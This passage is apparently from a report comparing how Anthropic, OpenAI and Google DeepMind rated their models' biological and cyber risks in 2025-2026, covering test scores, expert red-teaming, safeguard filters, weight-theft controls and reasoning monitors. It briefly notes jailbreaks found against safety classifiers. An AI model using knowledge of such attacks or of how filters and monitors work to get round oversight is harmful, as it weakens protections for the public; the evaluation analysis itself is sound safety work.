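| Long virology task 2 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Safe below 0.5; dangerous above 0.8 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The two virology tasks test whether a model can complete a long technical job by itself. On the first, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern, and did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. That decision was arguably lenient, though the other results were weaker. Opus 4 scored in the middle zone on the second task, and the knowledge questions showed no progress. The knowledge questions are a poor guide, however, because Anthropic warned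 that human grading made them unreliable, and it gives Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in one model card and 18 in the next.

Other tests had stopped being informative. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average of 22.1% on SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test. Opus 4 also matched or beat people on three of four sets of public questions about laboratory work. However, no Claude model could fully complete a test that involved getting past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders.

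Experts' impressions may have mattered as much as the scores. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

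Together, this evidence reasonably supports "cannot rule out" but only weakly supports "reached". Most of it comes from tests of planning and knowledge, and Anthropic had little evidence about what people could do in a laboratory. In 2024 it ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some of whom could use Claude. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts suppose. With eight people and fairly basic tasks, the pilot can't provide more than a hint, and Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study.

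### What ASL-3 changed

The main new safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of real-time filters, or classifiers. These are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's replies as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. When it re-ran its biology prompts, which were simple, direct requests, the new safeguards blocked every harmful response. But Anthropic acknowledged that its testing against determined attackers and its reward scheme for outside hackers had turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it said it had found remedies. It could also exempt vetted organisations from the filters so that legitimate researchers could keep working.

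The remaining measures were meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause a surge in traffic that the security team could notice.

When a user asked Opus 4 for help attacking a network, the only safeguards were still the model's ordinary training to refuse and Anthropic's monitoring for abuse.

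In September, Anthropic answered people who doubted that biology deserved this priority. It said an attack with a virus would be unusually severe because the effects could spread far beyond the first target. It added that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment had lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect the public. The first reason, like most of the company's arguments, concerns severity, but the second also bears on timing. If materials are getting easier to obtain, the main remaining obstacle is knowledge, which a chatbot can help provide. Even so, Anthropic described the risk as low in probability and high in impact, and said its own staff disagreed about how large it was. It didn't claim that a biological attack was closer than a serious cyberattack.

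### Ruling out the next level

A company that applies ASL-3 must also show that the model doesn't need ASL-4, which in biology concerns models that could help state weapons programmes. Anthropic relied on three tests to show this.

- A biosecurity expert spent two days discussing weapons design with versions of Opus 4 that had no safeguards. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.
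- In six computing tasks related to the study of pathogens, all the models fell clearly below the safe line on four. On the other two, a good share of answers scored above it, and Anthropic found that models could sometimes look up or remember an answer without working it out.
- On SecureBio's questions about creative engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error.

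The first and third of these show that Opus 4 was little better than its predecessor, but they don't quite show that it was safe. Anthropic recognized this problem with the creative biology test, on which SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%. The models were already far ahead of that, and nobody knew what score would be alarming. Anthropic also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which a model passes an important threshold through a series of small improvements, none of which stands out. It therefore treated the test as weak evidence.

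Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was substantially below the ASL-4 threshold as a whole. The expert's report and the four failed computing tasks were reasonable grounds for this conclusion.

### The same models as hackers

Anthropic tested for cyber risk mostly with capture-the-flag challenges, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in up to 30 attempts. In February, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.7 had solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, up from 11 and 2 for the previous model. The testers skipped the hardest challenges because the model had done so poorly on the medium ones. Anthropic said it was uncertain whether the harm from this kind of help with cyberattacks would be catastrophic.

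One February result looked more serious. The testers connected Sonnet 3.7 to Incalmo, software from academic researchers that handles the low-level work of an attack, and had the model attack three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. In two of the three, the model stole all the target data. Anthropic saw no immediate danger because Incalmo did not work outside those simulations, but it said the result foreshadowed the part models might soon play in attack and defence.

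By May Anthropic was informally using the ASL labels for cyber capabilities. It used "ASL-3" for substantially helping unsophisticated attackers or letting elite attackers work at larger scale, and "ASL-4" for helping poorly resourced states operate like the best hacking groups in the world. Across the five categories for which Anthropic gave figures, Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium and 3 of 14 hard. It was also the first Claude model to solve a challenge involving a whole network without special assistance. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did "not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", and attributed the improvement to better coding and reasoning over long tasks.

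This verdict was easier to reach because the burden of proof was lighter for cyber: Anthropic only had to find that the tests had not shown the models to be dangerous. If Anthropic had made its informal "ASL-3" for cyber a formal threshold, with the same rule as for biology, the May decision would have been much harder, because it would have had to show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below that level. One scenario it had in mind was a large increase in small attacks by unskilled people. It noted that companies already lose between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year to cyberattacks, and that in attacks on websites even a moderate success rate could give meaningful help, particularly to novices. Opus 4 solved all 11 of the easy website challenges.

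A rule from February supports this. Anthropic said it would test for the higher cyber level if a model solved medium challenges in networks, in breaking into remote servers and in at least one other category. Opus 4 solved at least one in each of the first two, and others in cryptography and websites. On a loose reading, it met the condition. That only required Anthropic to run a harder set of tests, which it did, and no safeguards depended on them.

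But the scores don't suggest that hacking was advancing faster than biology in the first half of the year. On medium challenges, the success rate was 31% for Sonnet 3.7 and 33% for Opus 4, although the sets of challenges differed. Uplift in the acquisition trial grew by about two-thirds over the same months. These measures have little in common because the biology trial tested people working with a model, while the hacking tests measured the model alone. Anthropic published no trial of novices attempting a cyberattack with Claude's help, so its cards don't show whether Claude helped novices more with biology or with hacking.

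### From August to November

The next two verdicts added less information than they seem to. Opus 4.1, released in August, was a modest update. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the policy required full new tests only when a model was "notably more capable", meaning that it had at least four times the effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, without trials on people or interviews by experts, and found little change. The model scored 0.86 on the first virology task, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4 in the same round of tests, and did slightly worse than Opus 4 on the second. It solved 18 of 35 public hacking challenges, two more than Opus 4.

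Sonnet 4.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that it outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests, and Anthropic concluded that it needed the same protection. Anthropic still could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold. By this reasoning, once Opus 4 had ASL-3 as a precaution, any stronger model would get it too, even if nobody had learned anything new about biology. The September decision is therefore weak evidence of how biological risk had changed since May.

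Anthropic reported "meaningful improvements" in cyber capabilities, particularly in finding vulnerabilities and analysing code. In the May card, the hacking tests came near the end of the chapter on policy evaluations. The September card had a separate chapter on them, which included tests of fixing flaws as well as finding them.

In early October Anthropic went further and argued that AI had reached a turning point in cyber security, because models had become useful in practice for security work. It was writing mainly for defenders, and wanted them to adopt the tools before attackers gained too much of an advantage. This was the closest it came in 2025 to saying that models already had significant cyber capabilities. The post on why biology was especially concerning had come out only a month earlier, but the two are compatible, since the October statement is about what models could already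 do and the biology post is mostly about how bad the worst outcome would be.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, under ASL-2 in October and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 in November. It judged that Opus 4.5 still fell short of the next biological threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached it. In May the company had been sure that Opus 4 was far from that level. Its confidence that its models lacked dangerous biological capabilities therefore weakened twice in 2025, first over help for novices and then over help for state programmes. Its models' biological and cyber capabilities both advanced in the autumn.

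### What followed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but the new version still treated cyber differently from biology. In May, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed the areas Anthropic had evaluated under the policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious risks from misaligned models.

By then the company had already restricted a model because of its hacking ability. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. This was a tighter limit than the one Anthropic had imposed over biology, since anyone could use Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic acted on cyber risk without having a threshold for it, so the list of thresholds triggered is an incomplete record of what worried the company.

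For biology, the later policy has two thresholds, CB-1 and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. By then, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical review posted on LessWrong, objected that version 3.3 of the policy had replaced the old test, whether a model could significantly help attackers in general, with whether it could stand in for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. The review called this a strictly harder threshold to pass and complained that Anthropic had described the change as a clarification. If the review is right, the finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 is less reassuring than it would have been under the earlier definition.

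In 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had reached its lower biological threshold, which partly supports the precaution it took in May 2025. But that finding doesn't show whether Opus 4 had crossed a similar threshold sixteen months earlier. Anthropic also never went back to assess its 2025 models' cyber capabilities under the rule it had used for biology.

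## What did OpenAI conclude about its models?

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a formal threshold for cyber as well as for biology, so it had to judge each of its major models against both. It began treating its leading models as High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber in February 2026. Both times it acted as a precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model had reached the threshold.

| Model | Biology | Cyber |
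|---|---|---|
| Deep research (February 2025) | Below High | Below High |
| o3 and o4-mini (April) | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (17 July) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5 (7 August) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (18 November) | High, as a precaution | Below High, but OpenAI expected models to cross soon |
| GPT-5.2 (11 December) | High, as a precaution | Below High, with no "plausible chance" of reaching it |
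| GPT-5.2-Codex (18 December) | High, as a precaution | Below High, but OpenAI expected models to cross soon |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | High, as a precaution | High, as a precaution |

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, before it revised its framework in April. It did not rate deep research High in biology or cyber, since ChatGPT agent was the first product it classified as High in biology, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first it treated as High in cyber.

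### Why ChatGPT agent became High in biology

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's ability to gather and compare sources with a browser and a command line that the model could operate itself. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High capability. It applied the safeguards anyway, because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and this one was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold. Anthropic had the same worry, which it called a "frog-boiling effect", but used it only to discount a reassuring test result, whereas OpenAI based a classification on it.

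The biological results were mixed.

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with other models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40%, as even GPT-4o was |
| 108 questions on repairing faulty laboratory protocols | Highest score | Below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs (42%) |
| Questions on knowledge that people pick up mainly in the laboratory | All the models fell in the same range | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
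| Ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | No human score given |

The last result looks like the largest gain partly because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, which was ChatGPT agent's strength. On tasks that didn't need such searches, SecureBio put ChatGPT agent at roughly o3's level. The test on laboratory protocols also shows how much web access can distort a score. In April, OpenAI reported 43% for a version of o3 that could browse, just above the median scientist's score. By July, OpenAI had done more to stop models from finding the answers online, and o3 scored below the median scientist.

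OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse requests. They thought the model could greatly help some people, mainly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so the experts' most worrying finding concerned people slightly more skilled than that. OpenAI took account of them by designing its safeguards for novices and also for experts working with known threats, a group its definition of High leaves out.

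I think the card supports "cannot rule out" reasonably well, but nothing stronger. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, publicly took much the same view, writing that the company could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He also argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on few people having the knowledge. Nolan (2025) quoted him in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, but explained the classification as meaning that the model "can" give novices meaningful assistance. This presented a precaution as a finding, although the article mentioned the missing evidence a few paragraphs later.

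The safeguards resembled Anthropic's. One automated filter flagged conversations about biology, and a second, slower model identified answers to block. OpenAI reported that the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples. OpenAI also believed that an attacker would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months, which would give the company time to find and ban the account.

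### Why the same model stayed below High in cyber

In the July card, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well on cyber tasks as o3, which had been below High. On capture-the-flag challenges, the agent scored slightly higher than o3 and o4-mini at college level and slightly lower at high-school and professional level. OpenAI also had the models attack two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online shop and an easier one with only two machines. No model completed either exercise alone or with hints. They succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

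So ChatGPT agent was at most a small advance on o3 in either field. OpenAI reached different verdicts because it considered earlier models already near the biology threshold, while in cyber they could not finish a two-computer exercise that it had designed to be easy. This is fairly good evidence that its models were closer to the biology threshold than to the cyber one in July. However, OpenAI tested biology mostly with questions and cyber with whole tasks, and a model can more easily look capable when it only has to answer questions.

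### GPT-5 and the change in OpenAI's caution

Three weeks later OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology too. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and described it as still on the cusp of doing so. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later versions.

GPT-5 was hardly better at biology than o3. On SecureBio's main virology test it scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. GPT-5 did worse than o3 on a test about human pathogens (53.7% against 58.3%) and slightly better on the hardest general biology questions (47.6% against 44.1%). Yet on 18 June OpenAI had described o3 as below High. Two models with nearly the same biological scores therefore received different verdicts within two months. The main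 thing that had changed was how willing OpenAI was to act on doubt. (The practical difference was smaller than the labels imply, because OpenAI had already put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3.)

OpenAI found GPT-5 comparable to o3 in cyber as well. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was the first model to complete the online-shop exercise, but only with hints. The outside testers, Pattern Labs (later renamed Irregular), saw more improvement over o3. GPT-5 solved several of their challenges that o3 had failed, including one that required it to work out how four machines communicated and then impersonate one of them. But it solved none of their four hard challenges, and they concluded that it would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker.

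### How much of the rise from 27% to 76% was real

In December, OpenAI based its case for urgency on the rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27% to 76%. The two models' system cards describe most of the test in the same way.

| | GPT-5, August | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Over 100 public challenges at high-school, college and professional level | Public challenges picked by the same criteria, professional level only |
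| Tools | A Linux machine with common hacking tools | The same |
| Attempts | 16 runs, scored on the chance of success within 12 tries | The same |
| Length of work | Not trained to continue beyond one context window | Up to ten context windows |

In its December post, OpenAI did not say how difficult the challenges behind the August and November percentages were. Both percentages are probably for professional challenges, since OpenAI reported only those in November. If the August figure included easier challenges, the real improvement was larger.

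OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model would succeed at least once in 12 tries, so a model can score 76% on this test and still fail on most of its attempts. A model with a chance p of succeeding on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)^12 chance of succeeding at least once. If all the challenges were equally hard, a score of 27% would mean that the model succeeds on about 2.6% of its tries, and a score of 76% would mean about 11%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so the true rates are higher.

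The important difference between the two tests is in the last row of the table. A context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once, and a long hacking attempt fills it with logs and failed commands. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to use compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model can continue in a new window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) names this ability to keep going on long tasks as one of the main causes of the improvement.

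Two other results suggest that it was right. Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found it no better than GPT-5. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, whereas GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. On CVE-Bench, a public test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored eight points above GPT-5.1 and eleven points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that could work for longer, therefore scored 19 points above GPT-5.1, a general model of the same generation.

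I would still count the rise as real, because compaction is part of the product and an attacker with access to the model could use it too. Results on OpenAI's simulated networks also suggest a large improvement. On the four exercises for which the November card gives results for all the models, GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 one, GPT-5-Codex two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all four. But the two percentages are a poor basis for a trend line, because scores had been nearly flat from o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, and then rose sharply with a coding model that had a new way of working. Progress was uneven again in December, when GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score yet on professional capture-the-flag challenges but passed only 8 of 11 network exercises, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

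Biology scores rose much less steeply over the same months. On OpenAI's unpublished questions about errors in real laboratory work, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point in August, and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 by three in December. On the test of repairing laboratory protocols, every model was still below the median scientist at the end of the year. That test had plenty of room for higher scores, so a ceiling cannot explain the lack of progress there. Refusals might explain some of it. In August OpenAI had used versions of its models trained not to refuse, but it did not list them among its methods for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in one biological test. Even so, the autumn results suggest that models were approaching the cyber threshold faster than the biological one.

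### Why 76% was still below High

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed three skills: finding advanced flaws that mattered in practice, carrying out an attack end to end, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. It matched its three tests to these skills and said that a model would have to excel at all three tests to be rated High, though even that might not be enough. A capture-the-flag score alone could not be enough, because these challenges follow a route laid out in advance and test only isolated technical skills.

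GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short mainly on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. The score was the model's success rate in single attempts at finding flaws that OpenAI's specialists considered fairly straightforward. It did significantly better than earlier models, but OpenAI wrote that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are "incompatible" with attacks at the scale High describes. The simulated network exercises were more lenient, because the model had to succeed only once in 16 tries and no defenders were watching, but it still failed the most sophisticated one.

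OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended that the company leave the model below High, though it seems to have had some doubts about the tests behind that verdict. It asked for harder cyber tests, faster work on safeguards and more effort to make sure that outside testers saw the model at its best. It also suggested looking at whether models could do serious cyber harm in ways that the framework's two routes to High do not cover.

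OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) again based its conclusion, this time about GPT-5.2-Codex, on consistency. The model succeeded in about 80% of its attempts at two of Irregular's three kinds of challenge, but it solved none in a newer Irregular test that required planning a multi-stage attack and recovering when something went wrong.

OpenAI required stronger evidence for cyber in November than it had for biology in July. In July, it was enough that earlier models were close to the biology threshold and the new one was slightly better. In November, OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cyber and expected models to cross the cyber threshold "in the near future", but it still waited for evidence that this model had crossed it.

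### The forecasts of June and December

| | Biology, 18 June | Cyber, 10 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach" High | Planning "as though each new model could reach" High |
| Release | No High model until OpenAI is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks | No such pledge in the post |
| Ordinary users | High-level answers without the details a novice would need | Refusals for clear abuse, but "maximally helpful" answers for defence and education |
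| Vetted users | Fuller access for selected institutions, still in development | Tiered access for defenders, "soon" |
| Time until the first High classification | 29 days | 57 days |

The June statement was firmer than the December one. In June OpenAI predicted that its models would reach High, and promised to delay a release, limit who could use a model or turn off features if necessary, even if that disappointed users. In December it described reaching High only as a planning assumption and did not repeat the promise. The omission probably made no formal difference, because the framework already required safeguards before release in both fields. OpenAI also conceded in December that no system could completely prevent misuse in cyber security without badly hampering defenders. Most of its new commitments that month were meant to help defenders, and included free scanning for some open-source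 projects and a council of security practitioners to advise the company.

OpenAI had made a cyber forecast before the December post. On 18 November, it wrote in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future, a prediction much like the one in June. The two forecasts were therefore five months apart, slightly less than the gap between the June and December posts.

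On 11 December, a day after the post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 did not have a "plausible chance" of reaching High in cyber. In the same card, it put the model at about the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A week later, it repeated in relation to GPT-5.2-Codex that models would cross the High threshold soon. These statements are compatible, since a company can plan for the worst and then find that a finished model falls short. But it is odd to deny that a model had a "plausible chance" when it was roughly level with one that had prompted a warning three weeks earlier. The December post is better evidence of what OpenAI was preparing for than of what its models could do at the time.

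Both forecasts came true, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI could foresee the danger, because OpenAI made both the forecasts and the classifications, and each classification was a precaution.

### The 203 days between the two classifications

OpenAI first classified a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025 and in cyber on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the cyber classification and explained it in almost the same words the company had used for biology. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks and was "taking a precautionary approach". OpenAI introduced safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. Altman was less cautious, writing that this was the first model that "hits" High for cyber security.

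OpenAI was readier to act on doubt about biology in July than about cyber in November, but biology would still have come first if it had always acted once its models were close to a threshold. Under that standard, it would probably have classified GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in cyber in November. It would also have classified o3 as High in biology in April, since it later described its earlier models as on the cusp. The gap would have been about seven months, roughly the same as the actual one. If OpenAI had instead always waited for definitive evidence, it would not have made either classification when it did, and we can't tell which would have come first. In December it still described GPT-5.2 as on the cusp in biology.

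GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model. OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High in cyber came a month later, on 5 March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Because ChatGPT agent was a general product, one might count to that date instead, which gives an interval of 231 days. OpenAI had also begun in December to explain High in cyber as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. The framework refers to automating an intrusion, which sounds harder than assisting with one, so a looser reading of the threshold may have made the cyber date earlier and the interval shorter.

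### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI raised its assessment of its models' cyber capabilities again within months. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and expert opinion. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and set up automated monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt dangerous actions, even during training.

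In September OpenAI classified the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cyber. OpenAI's cyber ratings had risen from below High to Critical in about nine months. The August post mentioned biology only as a precedent, describing how OpenAI had prepared for the High level in June 2025, and did not rate Astra's biological capabilities.

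## What did Google DeepMind conclude about its models?

Google DeepMind's first warning of 2025 was about cyber capabilities, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In the spring it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, its Critical Capability Level for help with high-impact attacks. The model was below the alert threshold for CBRN. In August the company could not rule out that a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the Critical Capability Level for CBRN. It withdrew that conclusion in November, which left only the cyber alert.

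| Model (2025) | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 9 May, and again in June) | Below the alert threshold | At the alert threshold, below the Critical Capability Level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | At the alert threshold; cannot rule out the Critical Capability Level | At the alert threshold, below the Critical Capability Level |
| Deep Think, reassessed (November) | Below the Critical Capability Level | Below the Critical Capability Level |
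| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Below the alert threshold | At the alert threshold, below the Critical Capability Level |

### When the cyber alert became public

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. A week later, Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among its evaluations but gave no results from them. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

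Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that this was "meager documentation". He suggested that either Google had not finished its safety tests or it had a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all users. Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

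Google did give results, including the cyber alert, in the 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It also said that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level. So Google may not have thought it needed new results before the March release.

In the May edition, Google also corrected some earlier results for the March version of the model, so it had probably already published the cyber alert in an edition that came out after 16 April. The alert was public by 9 May, before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 later that month and before OpenAI made its June forecast about biology. Google repeated the verdict with newer scores in its June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, but dating the alert from that report would wrongly place it after Anthropic's biology verdict.

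The alert was a fairly weak claim, because Google sets its alert thresholds well below the Critical Capability Levels and wrote only that it was "possible" that revisions in the next few months would reach the level for cyber. Anthropic had given a similar warning about biology in February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the first warning of 2025 was about biology if warnings about future models count.

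### What the alert led Google to do

Google uses an alert threshold to judge how long it can rely on old tests. In May, it wrote that if a model stayed below the threshold, Google could "assume" that no model developed before the next regular tests would reach the Critical Capability Level. In June, it softened this, writing that a model was "unlikely" to reach that level before then. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google no longer has that assurance. It responded to the cyber alert by planning to test models more often and speed up its work on mitigations.

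The cyber alert led Google to repeat some of the cyber tests when it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May. The new version was still below the Critical Capability Level. Google did not repeat the CBRN tests, because the March version had been below the CBRN alert threshold. The cyber alert did not require Google to hold the model back or to get approval for a safety case.

### The evidence behind the first alert

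Google's older hacking tests were no longer informative. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy capture-the-flag challenges but only 1 of 13 hard ones, so some tests were too easy to show progress and others too hard. The tests also measured only whether a model could carry out an attack alone, and a model that can't might still save a human team a lot of work.

The alert was based mainly on a newer set of challenges, which Google began calling the key skills benchmark in June. Google developed it from a framework covering every phase of a cyberattack, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 2 April. Google took 48 challenges from an outside supplier and matched them to four skills: finding information about a target, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student,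 and hard ones an experienced professional.

According to the May card, the March version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which was enough to trigger the alert. In June, Google reported 6 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and called this "surprisingly high aptitude". Google did not say what score triggers the alert. Outside testers using simulated company networks also found the model much better at cyber tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

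The same model also beat earlier Gemini models on all three sets of multiple-choice questions that Google used for biology and chemistry, and experts judged some of its longer answers precise and potentially actionable. But it did not consistently help with the steps where an attacker would most likely fail, and Gemini 2.0 could already give many of the same answers. An outside group of specialists acted as attackers and tried to make a workable plan with the model's help, but found its steps too broad to enable someone with bad intentions.

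The cyber alert depended largely on how many challenges the model solved, whereas the biology verdict depended on experts' judgement of its answers. A threshold for an alert is easier to set on a count than on a judgement, which may be part of the reason Google's first alert was for cyber.

In June, Google thought that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN level, while OpenAI expected its own upcoming models to reach High in biology. Their current models had similar scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 83.3%, according to the May card. The companies probably disagreed more about how much help would count as dangerous than about how much their models knew.

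### Deep Think, with both fields in one table

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that considers several possible solutions in parallel before it answers. In a May post, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was taking extra time for safety tests before a wide release. It published the results on 1 August in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), where one table gives its conclusions on both biological and cyber capabilities.

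| Critical Capability Level | Main result | Level reached? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys" | More evaluation needed; safeguards in place |
| Cyber Autonomy 1 | Older hacking tests: 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium, 3 of 13 hard | No |
| Cyber Uplift 1 | Key skills benchmark: 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard | No |

Deep Think was at the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached in the spring. For CBRN, Google wrote in one passage that Deep Think was at the alert threshold, and in another that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first would think Google was equally worried about cyber and CBRN.

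In August, Google's verdict on Deep Think was more serious for CBRN, the category that includes biology, than for cyber. Google said the model fell short of the dangerous level in cyber but would not say the same for CBRN, where its verdict was "cannot rule out", a step above an alert. The cyber alert had come first, and was public at least twelve weeks before the CBRN one.

#### The fifteen experts

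Google based its CBRN conclusion mainly on an exercise with 15 experts, eight of its own and seven from outside. They worked through specific scenarios and examined everything that an attacker with few resources would need to do. Google then asked them how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

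Google did not publish the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how large "substantial" was. The exercise also measured something different from Anthropic's trial, in which people wrote plans with and without a model. Google's experts judged what an attacker could do, so any mistake in their assumptions about that attacker would affect the result.

Other evidence was weaker. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test. However, Google regards the knowledge in those tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Outside testers reported in interim results that the model sometimes gave specific, actionable technical help, but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes are a serious obstacle for a novice, who would not know which answers to trust. Google also said that a real attack is prone to failure and requires restricted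 materials and specialised skills.

#### What the verdict led Google to do

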